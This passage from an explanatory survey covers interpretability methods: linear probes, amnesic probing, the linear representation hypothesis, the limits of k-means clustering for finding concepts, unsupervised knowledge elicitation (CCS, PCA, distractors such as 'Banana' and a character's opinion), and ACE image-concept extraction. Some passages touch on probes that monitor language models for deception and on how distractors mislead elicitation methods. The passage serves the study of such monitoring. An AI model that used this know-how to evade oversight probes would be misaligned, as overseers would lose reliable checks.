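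The finding applies only to inputs like the ones tested. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls this "weak decodability". It uses "strong decodability" when a probe still works, without retraining, after researchers change the parts of the input that the property depends on. To test a probe for stripes, they might repaint a striped sofa in a plain colour and check that the probe no longer detects stripes.

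The geometry explains why the extra test matters. Zhang and colleagues prove that a flat boundary can separate a concept from everything else in a dataset only if the convex hulls of the two groups don't touch. A convex hull is the smallest region that contains a set of points and every straight line between them. But the boundary assigns every point on one side to the concept, however far it is from any example, and most of that space contains no data. The proof covers only the dataset, so it doesn't show whether the boundary would classify a new kind of picture correctly.

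In practice the two groups usually overlap. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scored individual tokens, which for images are patches, by their projection on a concept's direction. Even at the best layer, on average only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens that didn't. But most images of a concept contained at least one token above that threshold. In the COCO photo collection, detecting concepts from the highest-scoring tokens gave an F1 score (which reflects both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all tokens. So a concept can be easy to detect in a whole image even when most of the patches that show it are hard to tell from the background.

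A probe also leaves open which concept it has found. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, the philosopher Räz (2023) argues that a set of examples never fully determines the concept it is meant to define. For example, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane, and pictures of aeroplanes will not distinguish the two.

Being able to read a concept from the activations also doesn't show that the network uses the concept, or that a single direction represents it and nothing else. A method without labels might still miss the concept, because the activations for the striped photographs can all lie on one side of a boundary without being close together.

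### Readable and used

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted properties from a language model's activations to test whether the model used them. The model was BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words. To delete parts of speech, for example, they trained a linear probe to predict them, removed the directions it relied on from every activation, then trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT complete its predictions from the altered activations. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

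Before any deletion, BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time. The word was in its input, so BERT mostly had to copy it to the output.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Commonest label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
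| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet deleting that information did not hurt BERT. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and that the last layer only retains them. They also found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much removing it hurt BERT, though with only six properties they could easily have missed a correlation.

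The results for grammatical relations are harder to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before any deletions. Deleting phrase starts now lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and deleting phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, while random deletions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. These small effects suggest that BERT makes slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to predict a hidden word.

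Researchers now generally agree that a probe can detect a concept the network doesn't use, and *Amnesic Probing* itself presents deletion as an addition to probing. If a probe does no better than chance, there is nothing to delete, so probing can serve as a first filter that takes little compute. However, a linear probe can miss a concept that later layers decode nonlinearly.

In defence of linear probes, *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used directions found by probes to steer language models' behaviour. It also cites the logit lens, which applies a model's final word-predicting step to its middle layers and shows that their activations already resemble predictions of the next word. The paper argues that linear methods succeed because of these models' architecture.

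For some purposes it doesn't matter whether a network uses the concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes probes that monitor language models for toxicity or deception, and these mainly need to be accurate. But a probe that relies on a correlate of the concept will fail when the correlation breaks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) mentions highly accurate probes that had picked up on the format of a task instead of its content. The paper's own experiments start with a direction that detects true statements and also changes a model's behaviour. The paper breaks this direction down into more specific features and argues that the features most similar to it need not be the ones that change the behaviour.

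### One concept, several directions

Elazar and colleagues needed ten more probes after the first to remove all the information about phrase ends from BERT, so no single probe had captured all of it.

The number of rounds depends on the procedure, though. For a property with two values, removing just one direction, the difference between the two groups' means, would leave no weighted sum of the activations higher on average for one group than for the other. The 22 deleted directions show how much redundancy a series of probes can exploit, but they don't prove that the concept needs 22 dimensions.

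Better evidence comes from comparing probes trained on different data. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. For each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box", it compared a CAV made from ADE20k with one made from Pascal, two collections of labelled photographs. The vectors worked well within their own collections, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for one and 0.88 for the other. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Of the five concepts listed individually, "ceiling" had the highest similarity, at 0.27, and "rock" had a slightly negative one.

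Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the photographs are the cause. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those from ADE20k, so their surroundings probably differ between the two collections. Whatever the cause, a researcher with only one of the collections would have found a good classifier without learning that another direction would work about as well.

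A direction can also carry more than one concept, like the entangled vectors for "red" and "triangle" that Nicolson and colleagues found. In an ordinary photograph that Goldberg and colleagues give as an example, a dog's reflection in a car mirror scored fairly high for "person" as well as "animal". Elazar and colleagues checked for such overlap by giving BERT the correct labels for the deleted property and retraining its last step. For detailed parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 92.7%, so the deletion had removed little else that mattered. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, which means the deleted directions had held other useful information.

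### Concepts that are harder to learn than classes

Explaining a class by its concepts usually assumes that the network first detects the concepts, such as a toilet and a bathtub, and then uses them to identify the class, such as a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that the concepts should then be easier to learn than the class. They trained linear classifiers for concepts on the activations of ResNet18, an image classifier, and compared the results with how well networks recognise the classes. They measured both by average precision, which is high when the true examples rank near the top, adjusted for how rare each concept or class is.

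The concepts were much harder to learn than the classes that researchers use them to explain. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, the collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scenes. For a set of bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and a standard method explained it with five concepts that all scored lower: "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%), "countertop" (12.6%), "bathtub" (11.1%) and "screen door" (9.6%). Each of ten randomly chosen scenes had at least one concept among its top five that scored lower than the scene itself.

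Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should only use concepts that are easy to learn. Their comparison puts concepts at a slight disadvantage, because the networks were trained directly on the classes, while the concepts were predicted by a linear classifier using activations learned for another purpose. Using activations from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, however. A network could also identify a bathroom reliably by combining several unreliable signs, so a low score for "bathtub" doesn't prove that bathtubs play no part in the prediction.

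Still, the result suggests another way a probe can mislead. If "bathroom" is easier to read from a layer than "toilet", a probe for toilets can do fairly well by detecting bathrooms. "Toilet" would then be readable because the layer encodes "bathroom", the class that the toilet concept was supposed to explain.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions, which would explain why linear probes work so often. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They criticize many of these papers for simply assuming the hypothesis to justify a linear method.

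The strong version holds that networks represent every concept as a direction, so a single counterexample is enough to refute it. Lee and colleagues list several, including the weekdays, which Engels and colleagues found on a circle, and an older type of network that stores a token's position in concentric layers. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is almost certainly true. But no failure to find a direction could refute it, and success with one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models.

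Park and colleagues (2024) give a more precise version, which concerns pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen". Its three claims are that the differences between the paired activations lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector to an activation changes the concept. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable way of measuring angles unifies these claims. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the proof covers only a model's last layer, and researchers routinely probe middle layers.

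Separability on new examples supports the claim about measurement, but the other two claims need separate evidence. For example, if each weekday were a single point on the circle, a straight line could separate any one of them from the rest. All seven days would then have perfect linear probes, even though they share two dimensions.

A failed probe is just as hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes that tried to tell black pieces from white ones were only 62–75% accurate, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. But probes that instead distinguished the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's were 99% accurate. The network represented the board linearly, but the first probes had tested for the wrong concept.

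Frequency in the training data also seems to matter. Merullo and colleagues, cited in the survey, studied two language models and found linear representations for relations whose terms often appear together, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive.

Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a linear representation should specify the model, layer, concept definition and test data. The claim about stripes would then be that they can be read from one layer of GoogLeNet, with one set of photographs used to define them and another to test the claim. This is much narrower than claiming that the network knows what stripes are, but researchers could disprove it with new photographs.

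## Why a separable concept need not form a cluster

A linear probe can separate striped from plain photographs if their activations differ reliably in one direction. A clustering algorithm has no labels to identify that direction. It groups activations by distance, which combines their differences in every direction, so if the photographs differ more in other ways, the clusters will reflect those differences instead. For k-means, probably the best-known clustering algorithm, a short calculation shows when this happens.

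### The k-means algorithm

To run k-means, a researcher chooses a number of clusters, k, and k starting centroids, which are often activations picked at random. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. Assign each activation to its nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the mean of the activations in its cluster.

It stops when the assignments no longer change. The quantity it reduces is the average squared distance from each activation to its centroid,

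J = (1/n) · Σ ‖aᵢ − cᵢ‖²

where n is the number of activations and cᵢ is the centroid of the cluster that contains aᵢ. Neither step can raise J. The first gives every activation the closest centroid available, and the second uses the fact that a group's mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to its members.

The algorithm always stops, but it may not reach the best division, and finding the best one takes too long for large datasets. Researchers therefore run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest J. A common refinement, k-means++, spreads out the starting centroids by picking them one at a time from the activations. Each activation's chance of being picked next is proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen.

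A researcher can't choose k by minimizing J, because the lowest possible J keeps falling as k grows and reaches zero when every activation has its own cluster. The researcher has to decide how fine the groups should be.

The choice of distance matters too. Ordinary distance gives more weight to neurons whose outputs vary more, and a neuron that varies ten times as much as another contributes a hundred times as much to J. Some researchers instead use cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two activations. Rumbelow chose it because, if concepts are directions, only the angle should matter. With cosine distance, it is important to centre the activations first by subtracting their average. Language-model activations share a large offset from the origin, so without centring they all point in roughly the same direction. Centring doesn't affect ordinary distance because it shifts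 every point by the same amount.

Rumbelow also kept each centroid fixed while processing the activations in a single pass. When she let centroids move as their clusters grew, some clusters often drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the data.

With k = 2 and Euclidean distance, the boundary between the clusters is the flat surface of points equally far from both centroids. So k-means also produces a linear classifier, and any two clusters it finds are linearly separable. But two linearly separable concepts need not match the clusters k-means finds, because many flat boundaries can separate concepts and k-means searches for the one that gives the lowest J.

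### How much a split by one concept removes

With a single cluster, J is the average squared distance from the overall mean. Suppose that a share p of the activations have a concept, that their mean is μ₁, and that the mean of the rest is μ₀. Write D for the difference μ₁ − μ₀. The overall mean is μ = pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, so

μ₁ − μ = (1 − p)D and μ₀ − μ = −pD

For any group, the average squared distance to μ equals the average squared distance to the group's own mean plus the squared distance from that mean to μ. Giving each group its own centroid removes the second part. Weighted by the size of each group, the reduction in J is

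p · (1 − p)²‖D‖² + (1 − p) · p²‖D‖² = p(1 − p)‖D‖²

Splitting the activations by a concept reduces J by an amount that depends on how common the concept is and how far apart the two groups' means are. This amount does not measure whether there is a gap between the groups, which is what a linear probe needs.

### Two concepts in the same photographs

In a hypothetical set of photographs, half show outdoor scenes and half show striped objects, and the two properties are independent. The first number of each activation is +3 for outdoor scenes and −3 for other scenes, and the second is +1 for photographs with striped objects and −1 for those without. The activations therefore lie at four points, (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), with a quarter of the photographs at each. For each concept, a flat boundary perfectly separates the photographs that have it from those that don't.

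The average squared distance from the overall mean is 9 + 1 = 10. Splitting by "outdoors" removes ½ · ½ · 6² = 9 of these 10 units, while splitting by "striped" removes ½ · ½ · 2² = 1.

| Clusters | J |
|---|---|
| All photographs together | 10 |
| Outdoors; indoors | 1 |
| Striped; plain | 9 |
| Outdoors and striped; everything else | 6.67 |
| Outdoors and striped; outdoors and plain; indoors | 0.5 |
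| All four combinations | 0 |

With k = 2, the best division separates outdoor from indoor photographs, and both clusters contain a mix of striped and plain ones. With k = 4, the best division gives each combination its own cluster. This separates striped from plain photographs, but there is still no single cluster for "striped" because half the striped photographs are in one cluster and half in another.

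A run with k = 2 can also stop at the division into striped and plain. If the starting centroids are two of the four points chosen at random, both are outdoors or both are indoors a third of the time, and the run then stops at this division. With k-means++, this happens only 5% of the time. The standard protection against bad starting points is to keep the run with the lowest J. This makes the weaker concept harder to find, because J is 9 for the division into striped and plain and 1 for the division into outdoors and indoors.

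Real activations also vary in thousands of other directions. Suppose each activation in the example has 2,048 numbers, all with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. The noise adds about 20 units to J, so splitting by stripes now removes only 1 unit out of 30. A probe for stripes would still almost never make a mistake, because the noise in the stripes direction is only a tenth of the distance from each group's mean to the boundary.

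A set of m independent yes/no concepts has m directions to find but 2^m combinations, so 10 concepts give 1,024 clusters and 30 give over a billion. Most concepts are absent from most inputs, which rules out many combinations, but there are still about eight trillion ways to choose five concepts from a thousand. If k is smaller than the number of combinations, k-means has to merge some of them, and in examples like this one it merges those that differ only in the weaker concepts.

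A researcher can still recover the stripes direction from the four centroids. Subtracting "outdoors and plain" from "outdoors and striped" gives (0, 2), as does the same subtraction for the indoor pair. But the researcher has to work out which clusters to compare, which would be hard with 1,024 clusters. Factorisation methods, which represent each activation as a sum of parts, avoid this problem because they need only one part per concept.

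### Rare concepts and graded concepts

A rare concept removes little from J even if it changes activations a lot.

| Concept | Share of photographs | Distance between means | Reduction in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and weak | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Rare and strong | 0.01 | 3 | 0.089 |
| The same strong concept, made common | 0.5 | 3 | 2.25 |

The rare concept moves activations three times as far as the common one, but splitting by it removes only about a third as much variance. To remove the same amount, it would have to move activations about five times as far as the common one does.

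A researcher who trains a probe doesn't face this problem because she chooses the photographs. If half of them show the concept, p is 0.5 however rare the concept is elsewhere. Someone who clusters a general collection has to accept each concept's share of that collection, so changing the collection can change which concepts appear as clusters, even though the network is the same.

Other concepts come in degrees. Suppose that differences in brightness spread the photographs' activations evenly from −3 to +3 along one direction. Cutting this range in the middle gives two groups whose means are 3 apart, which removes 2.25 units of variance. Splitting by stripes in the earlier example removed only 1. If only brightness and stripes varied, k-means with k = 2 would therefore split the photographs at medium brightness, separating many similar pictures, rather than at the clean gap between striped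 and plain.

If only brightness varied, clustering with k = 3 would divide it into thirds, and k = 6 would divide it into sixths. The researcher's choice of k, rather than anything in the network, would then determine the number of brightness levels. A probe can put its boundary wherever the labels require, for example to pick out the brightest tenth.

### When clusters do match concepts

Clustering is better suited to mutually exclusive categories, because they don't occur in combination. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) train image classifiers on broad concepts such as "contains vegetables", then look for narrower concepts within each. Because a kitchen can contain both onions and carrots, they mainly use sparse autoencoders, which allow several concepts to be active at once. They discuss clustering as an alternative for narrower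 concepts that are mutually exclusive.

Other variation can still hide mutually exclusive categories. The days of the week are mutually exclusive, but Gupta and colleagues saw seven distinct clusters only after removing the effect of the surrounding text.

Clustering can also work when concepts occur together, if one of them dominates each activation. The clusters then reflect the dominant concepts and miss the weaker ones, a limitation Rumbelow accepts in her method.

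The last layer of an image classifier can come close to the ideal case for clustering. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets and carried on after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training images. They observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

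- The activations of training images from the same class converged on the class mean.
- The class means became equally far from the overall mean and from each other.
- The weights that the network uses to score each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision came to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean.

The last of these is the same as the assignment step in k-means. It also held on test images, where the network and the nearest-mean rule disagreed less and less as training went on.

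If the collapse were complete, k-means with one cluster per class would reduce J to zero on the training images. The k-means++ initialization would never pick two starting points from the same class, because all activations in a class would be at distance zero from each other.

But these clusters are the classes that people labelled for training, so finding them reveals little new. Other concepts are harder to find. Once all the zebra activations are identical, for example, no method can use them to tell which zebras are facing left.

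Concepts that several classes share give an especially clear case of separability without clusters. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and that two of them, zebras and tigers, are striped. With the class means all equally far apart, a flat boundary can separate any set of classes from the rest, so a probe for stripes would be perfect on the training images. To see what k-means would do, put q of C classes in one group and the rest in the other. The variance formula then gives

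p(1 − p)‖D‖² = [q(C − q) / C²] · [s²C / 2q(C − q)] = s² / 2C

where s is the distance between any two class means. The size of the group, q, cancels out, and which classes are in the group never mattered. With ten classes, every possible division into two groups removes exactly one ninth of J. Grouping zebras with tigers is no better than grouping zebras with teapots.

Real networks only approach this state. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse is gradual and begins before the training error reaches zero. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the activations of test images did not collapse for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and that in several settings more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new ones. This is compatible with what Papyan and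 colleagues found, because a network can agree with the nearest-mean rule on test images even if their activations aren't tightly packed. Still, a researcher who clusters new images should expect looser groups than the training images form.

### Truth, bananas and Alice

Experiments on language models directly test whether k-means finds the concept a researcher wants or the one that varies most. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find knowledge in a language model without labels, by looking for a difference between true and false statements in its activations. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such methods find truth.

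The methods start from contrast pairs. Each question appears once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", so one half of each pair is true and the other false. Farquhar and colleagues ran both halves through a model and recorded one activation for each. To remove the effect of the final word, the most obvious difference between the halves, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, did the same for "No", and rescaled both sets. They then subtracted the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair. If the model represents truth as a direction, the difference should point one way when the right answer is yes and the opposite way when it is no.

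They applied three unsupervised methods:

- k-means with k = 2, on the differences.
- Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences vary most and splits the pairs at zero along it.
- Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method that Burns and colleagues had introduced, which trains a linear probe to give the two halves of a pair opposite and confident answers.

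For comparison, Farquhar and colleagues trained a linear classifier with labels. They balanced the datasets so that each answer was right half the time. These conditions favoured k-means, since the concept had the best possible share, p = 0.5, and the largest competing difference had been removed. The methods produce two groups without identifying which is the true one, so they used whichever labelling was right more than half the time.

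The main tests used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt asked whether a review was positive or negative, and the methods did well on ordinary prompts. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. k-means and PCA sorted the pairs by the added word instead. The results of CCS varied with its random starting values, and many of its 50 runs identified the added word with 100% accuracy. A plot of the activations showed groups for both the added word and the review's sentiment, but the word groups were further apart.

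This is surprising, because both halves of a pair end in the same added word, so its effect should cancel in the subtraction. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* how the effect can survive. A model may have a separate direction for a combination of features, such as the answer "positive" followed by "Banana". The average difference between the two halves will then be one vector, B, for the Banana pairs and another, S, for the Shed pairs. Subtracting the overall average, (B + S)/2, leaves (B − S)/2 in every Banana pair and the opposite in every Shed pair. By the variance formula, splitting the pairs by word reduces the within-cluster variance by ¼‖B − S‖². If splitting them by the right answer would reduce it by less, the best division for k-means follows the word.

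Their remedy uses clustering to remove the distraction. They average the two halves of each pair, which cancels truth but keeps the added word, and cluster the averages. They then normalise each cluster separately, so that B is subtracted only from Banana pairs and S only from Shed pairs. The table shows probe accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B, a smaller language model, before and after this step. In the second pair of columns, the prompt includes the opinion of a fictional character, Alice, instead of an added word.

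| Method | Added word | Added word, clustered first | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion, clustered first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Classifier with labels | 0.94 | – | 0.85 | – |

The 0.94 shows that the right answer was still easy to read from the activations when the unsupervised methods performed close to chance. The remedy recovers much of the loss, but it works only if the distraction forms its own clusters and the right answer cancels out in the averages.

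Farquhar and colleagues also designed the opinion test, to try a more realistic distraction than a stray word. They described Alice as an expert on film reviews and added a random opinion from her to each prompt, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". With Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but classified the reviews poorly. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed a similar pattern only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Laurito and colleagues found a weaker effect in the models they tested.

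Farquhar and colleagues point out that the methods may have found something simpler than what Alice believes, namely whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer. The examples fit both concepts, and the pictures of aeroplanes that Räz discusses are ambiguous in the same way.

### Why a different objective did not help

CCS was supposed to do better than k-means because it looks for something specific to knowledge. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two halves of a pair, training minimises

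[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term is zero when the probe assigns one of the two a probability of 0.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes/no property of the questions can minimize the loss equally well. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero for every question. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could represent this property, or that training would find it.

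Laurito and colleagues explain which properties training is likely to find. Let X and Y be the projections of the two halves of a pair on some direction. Normalisation makes both averages zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The variance along a direction is large when the projections onto it are large and have opposite signs, which also makes the probe's answers confident and opposite. CCS therefore tends towards directions of high variance, as PCA does by definition. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. PCA and k-means performed similarly throughout the experiments.

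### Exceptions and later tests

The distraction did not always determine what the methods found. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" and "Shed" to a task about the topics of short texts, k-means and PCA still found the right answer with Chinchilla, because the answer varied more than the added word did. In another version of the topic task, example answers in the prompt showed Alice, now an anti-capitalist, always getting companies wrong. Nearly half of the CCS runs gave her answer for companies, but k-means and PCA mostly gave the correct one. A plot showed four clusters, as in the example with outdoor scenes and stripes, so a method that looks for two groups could have split them either way.

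Sometimes the methods failed without an obvious distraction. With T5-11B, an older model, all the unsupervised methods scored close to chance on the topic task, while a classifier trained with labels solved it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the model represented the answer linearly, but not prominently enough for the unsupervised methods to find. If so, the topic was a separable concept that didn't form a cluster. However, they report the classifier's accuracy on its own training data, which can be high by chance when activations have many dimensions. The 0.94 that Laurito and colleagues report is better evidence, because they held back 30% of the data for testing.

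Prompt wording can also matter. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, k-means and PCA did better with Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally. Whether the right answer formed a cluster therefore depended on the choice of prompt, and no one had a principled way to make that choice.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a different method, which searches for labels that a language model can easily predict from one another. The researchers made pairs of poems in which the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, although a simple search for the word "sun" would have labeled every pair correctly. The concept was easy to detect but unrelated to how the model judges poems.

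Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried a wider range of distractions on solutions to school maths problems. They tested CCS, PCA and several other methods, though not k-means, on Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suspect that agreement is the most prominent of the three distractions to the model, but they did not measure prominence separately.

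They also tested distractions that were already in the data. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, almost all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The exceptions combined many PCA directions, which fits the idea that the activations represented factual correctness, but not in the top direction. Combining directions did not reliably help on other tasks, and neither that nor the clustering remedy changed their overall conclusion.

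The paper's tests with unbalanced data are relevant to the prediction that rare concepts are hard to find. One task was to recognise malicious computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only one method scored an AUROC above 0.75. It was a probe trained on labelled examples from an unrelated task, and it reached 0.87 with the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B.

Results on the maths problems were mixed. If the training solutions are all correct or all incorrect, p(1 − p) is zero and correctness should contribute nothing to the variance. CCS and PCA got much worse when all the solutions were correct. But when all were incorrect, both did at least as well as on balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. The variance formula describes the training data, and a direction that varies there for some other reason may still separate right from wrong answers in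 the test.

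## Clustering image activations into concepts

Whether k-means finds a concept depends on what else varies in the data, so researchers can improve the odds by choosing what to cluster. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), one of the first attempts to find an image classifier's concepts automatically. ACE clusters pieces of photographs from a single class instead of whole photographs.

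### ACE step by step

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. For a class such as "police van", the procedure is:

1. Collect 50 training photographs of the class.
2. Cut each photograph into segments three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. The cutting algorithm, SLIC, groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Large pieces can contain whole objects, and small ones mostly contain textures.
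3. Resize each segment to the size of a full picture, with grey in any empty space, and run it through the network.
4. Record the activations from a late layer called "mixed_8" and cluster them using k-means with k = 25.
5. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centroid, and delete clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs.
6. Treat each remaining cluster as a set of concept images and rank the clusters by their TCAV scores for the class.

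The three rounds of cutting produce about 7,250 segments per class, and step 5 keeps at most 1,000 of them. That step can also delete clusters that k-means found correctly, such as a cluster of grass segments from one photograph.

Ghorbani and colleagues made these choices by trial. They tested other clustering algorithms, one of which typically returned 30 to 70 clusters that then needed merging. They chose "mixed_8" as a compromise, since earlier layers are better for comparing textures and colours and later ones for comparing objects. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, defaults to a layer called "mixed4c" and 10 clusters, and lets the user change both. Different settings can give a different dictionary for the same network.

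### Tests with people

The odd-one-out test described earlier is called intruder detection. After four practice questions, thirty participants answered 15 questions about ACE's clusters and 15 about concepts from Broden, the hand-labelled collection. On average they got 14.9 right for ACE and 14.6 for Broden, which are the 99% and 97% reported above. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the test can't show which set of concepts is more coherent.

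In a second test, 30 participants chose which of two sets of segments was more meaningful. One set contained four segments from the same cluster, and the other four random segments from the same class. They chose the cluster 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words accounted for 77% of the answers.

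The 56% understates how much people agreed, at least in the one question that Ghorbani and colleagues describe in detail. There, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". They had clearly seen the same thing but disagreed about how broad the concept was, and four examples aren't enough to settle that.

### Tests on the network

To test whether the network relies on the clusters, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new photographs from the 100 classes they had studied. They cut these into segments, assigned each segment to the most similar concept, and then removed or added concepts in order of TCAV score. Removing the top five made the network misclassify over 80% of the photographs it had got right. When they started from nothing and added the top five, the network recovered about 80% of its original accuracy.

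They also tried removing and adding concepts in random order and in reverse order, which helps rule out that any five concepts would work as well. But concepts differ in how much of a photograph they cover, and deleting a large area could do more damage than deleting a small one, regardless of what the areas show.

In another test, they pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified over 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes, and over 40% for more than half of the classes. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The network could predict "basketball" from jerseys alone and "zebra" from patches of zebra skin. This fits earlier evidence that such networks rely more on texture than on how an object's parts fit together. However, the coarsest segments can contain most of an object, so some of these images may have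 been easier to classify than images of scattered parts.

### How much of this is due to clustering

These results are for the whole procedure, and several of its steps make the task easier for k-means.

SLIC determines which parts of a photograph can become concepts, using the pixels but not the network. *FACE* (2025) argues that this splits up concepts and creates artificial edges. In its tests on ResNet-34 with 10,000 ImageNet photographs, adding and deleting ACE's concepts gave substantially lower scores than adding and deleting concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which writes each activation as a sum of a few parts. FACE is itself an NMF method, and ACE differs from it in both segmentation and grouping, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the lower scores.

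In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues provide evidence that the choice of image pieces can matter even when the grouping algorithm stays the same. They compared their method with CRAFT. Both methods find concepts with NMF, but CRAFT crops photographs at random, while theirs crops the areas where the network is most active. They showed 216 people an example image and asked which of three groups of five images shared its concept. Accuracy was 94.91% for their method and 69.33% for CRAFT. Some of the gap probably arises because their method also discards incoherent concepts and can merge near-duplicates. People's judgements of a concept therefore depend heavily on steps other than the grouping.

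Searching one class at a time also helps k-means. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of 50 basketball photographs. If jerseys appeared in no other class, they would be about a thousand times rarer across all of ImageNet, and by the variance formula k-means would be unlikely to give them a cluster.

ACE searches each class separately, so it can't show which concepts the classes share. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, searched 50 animal classes together and found a grass concept that was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. ACE would have to find grass separately for each animal. Fixing the number of clusters can also split one concept into several. In one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave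 open whether the network treats them differently.

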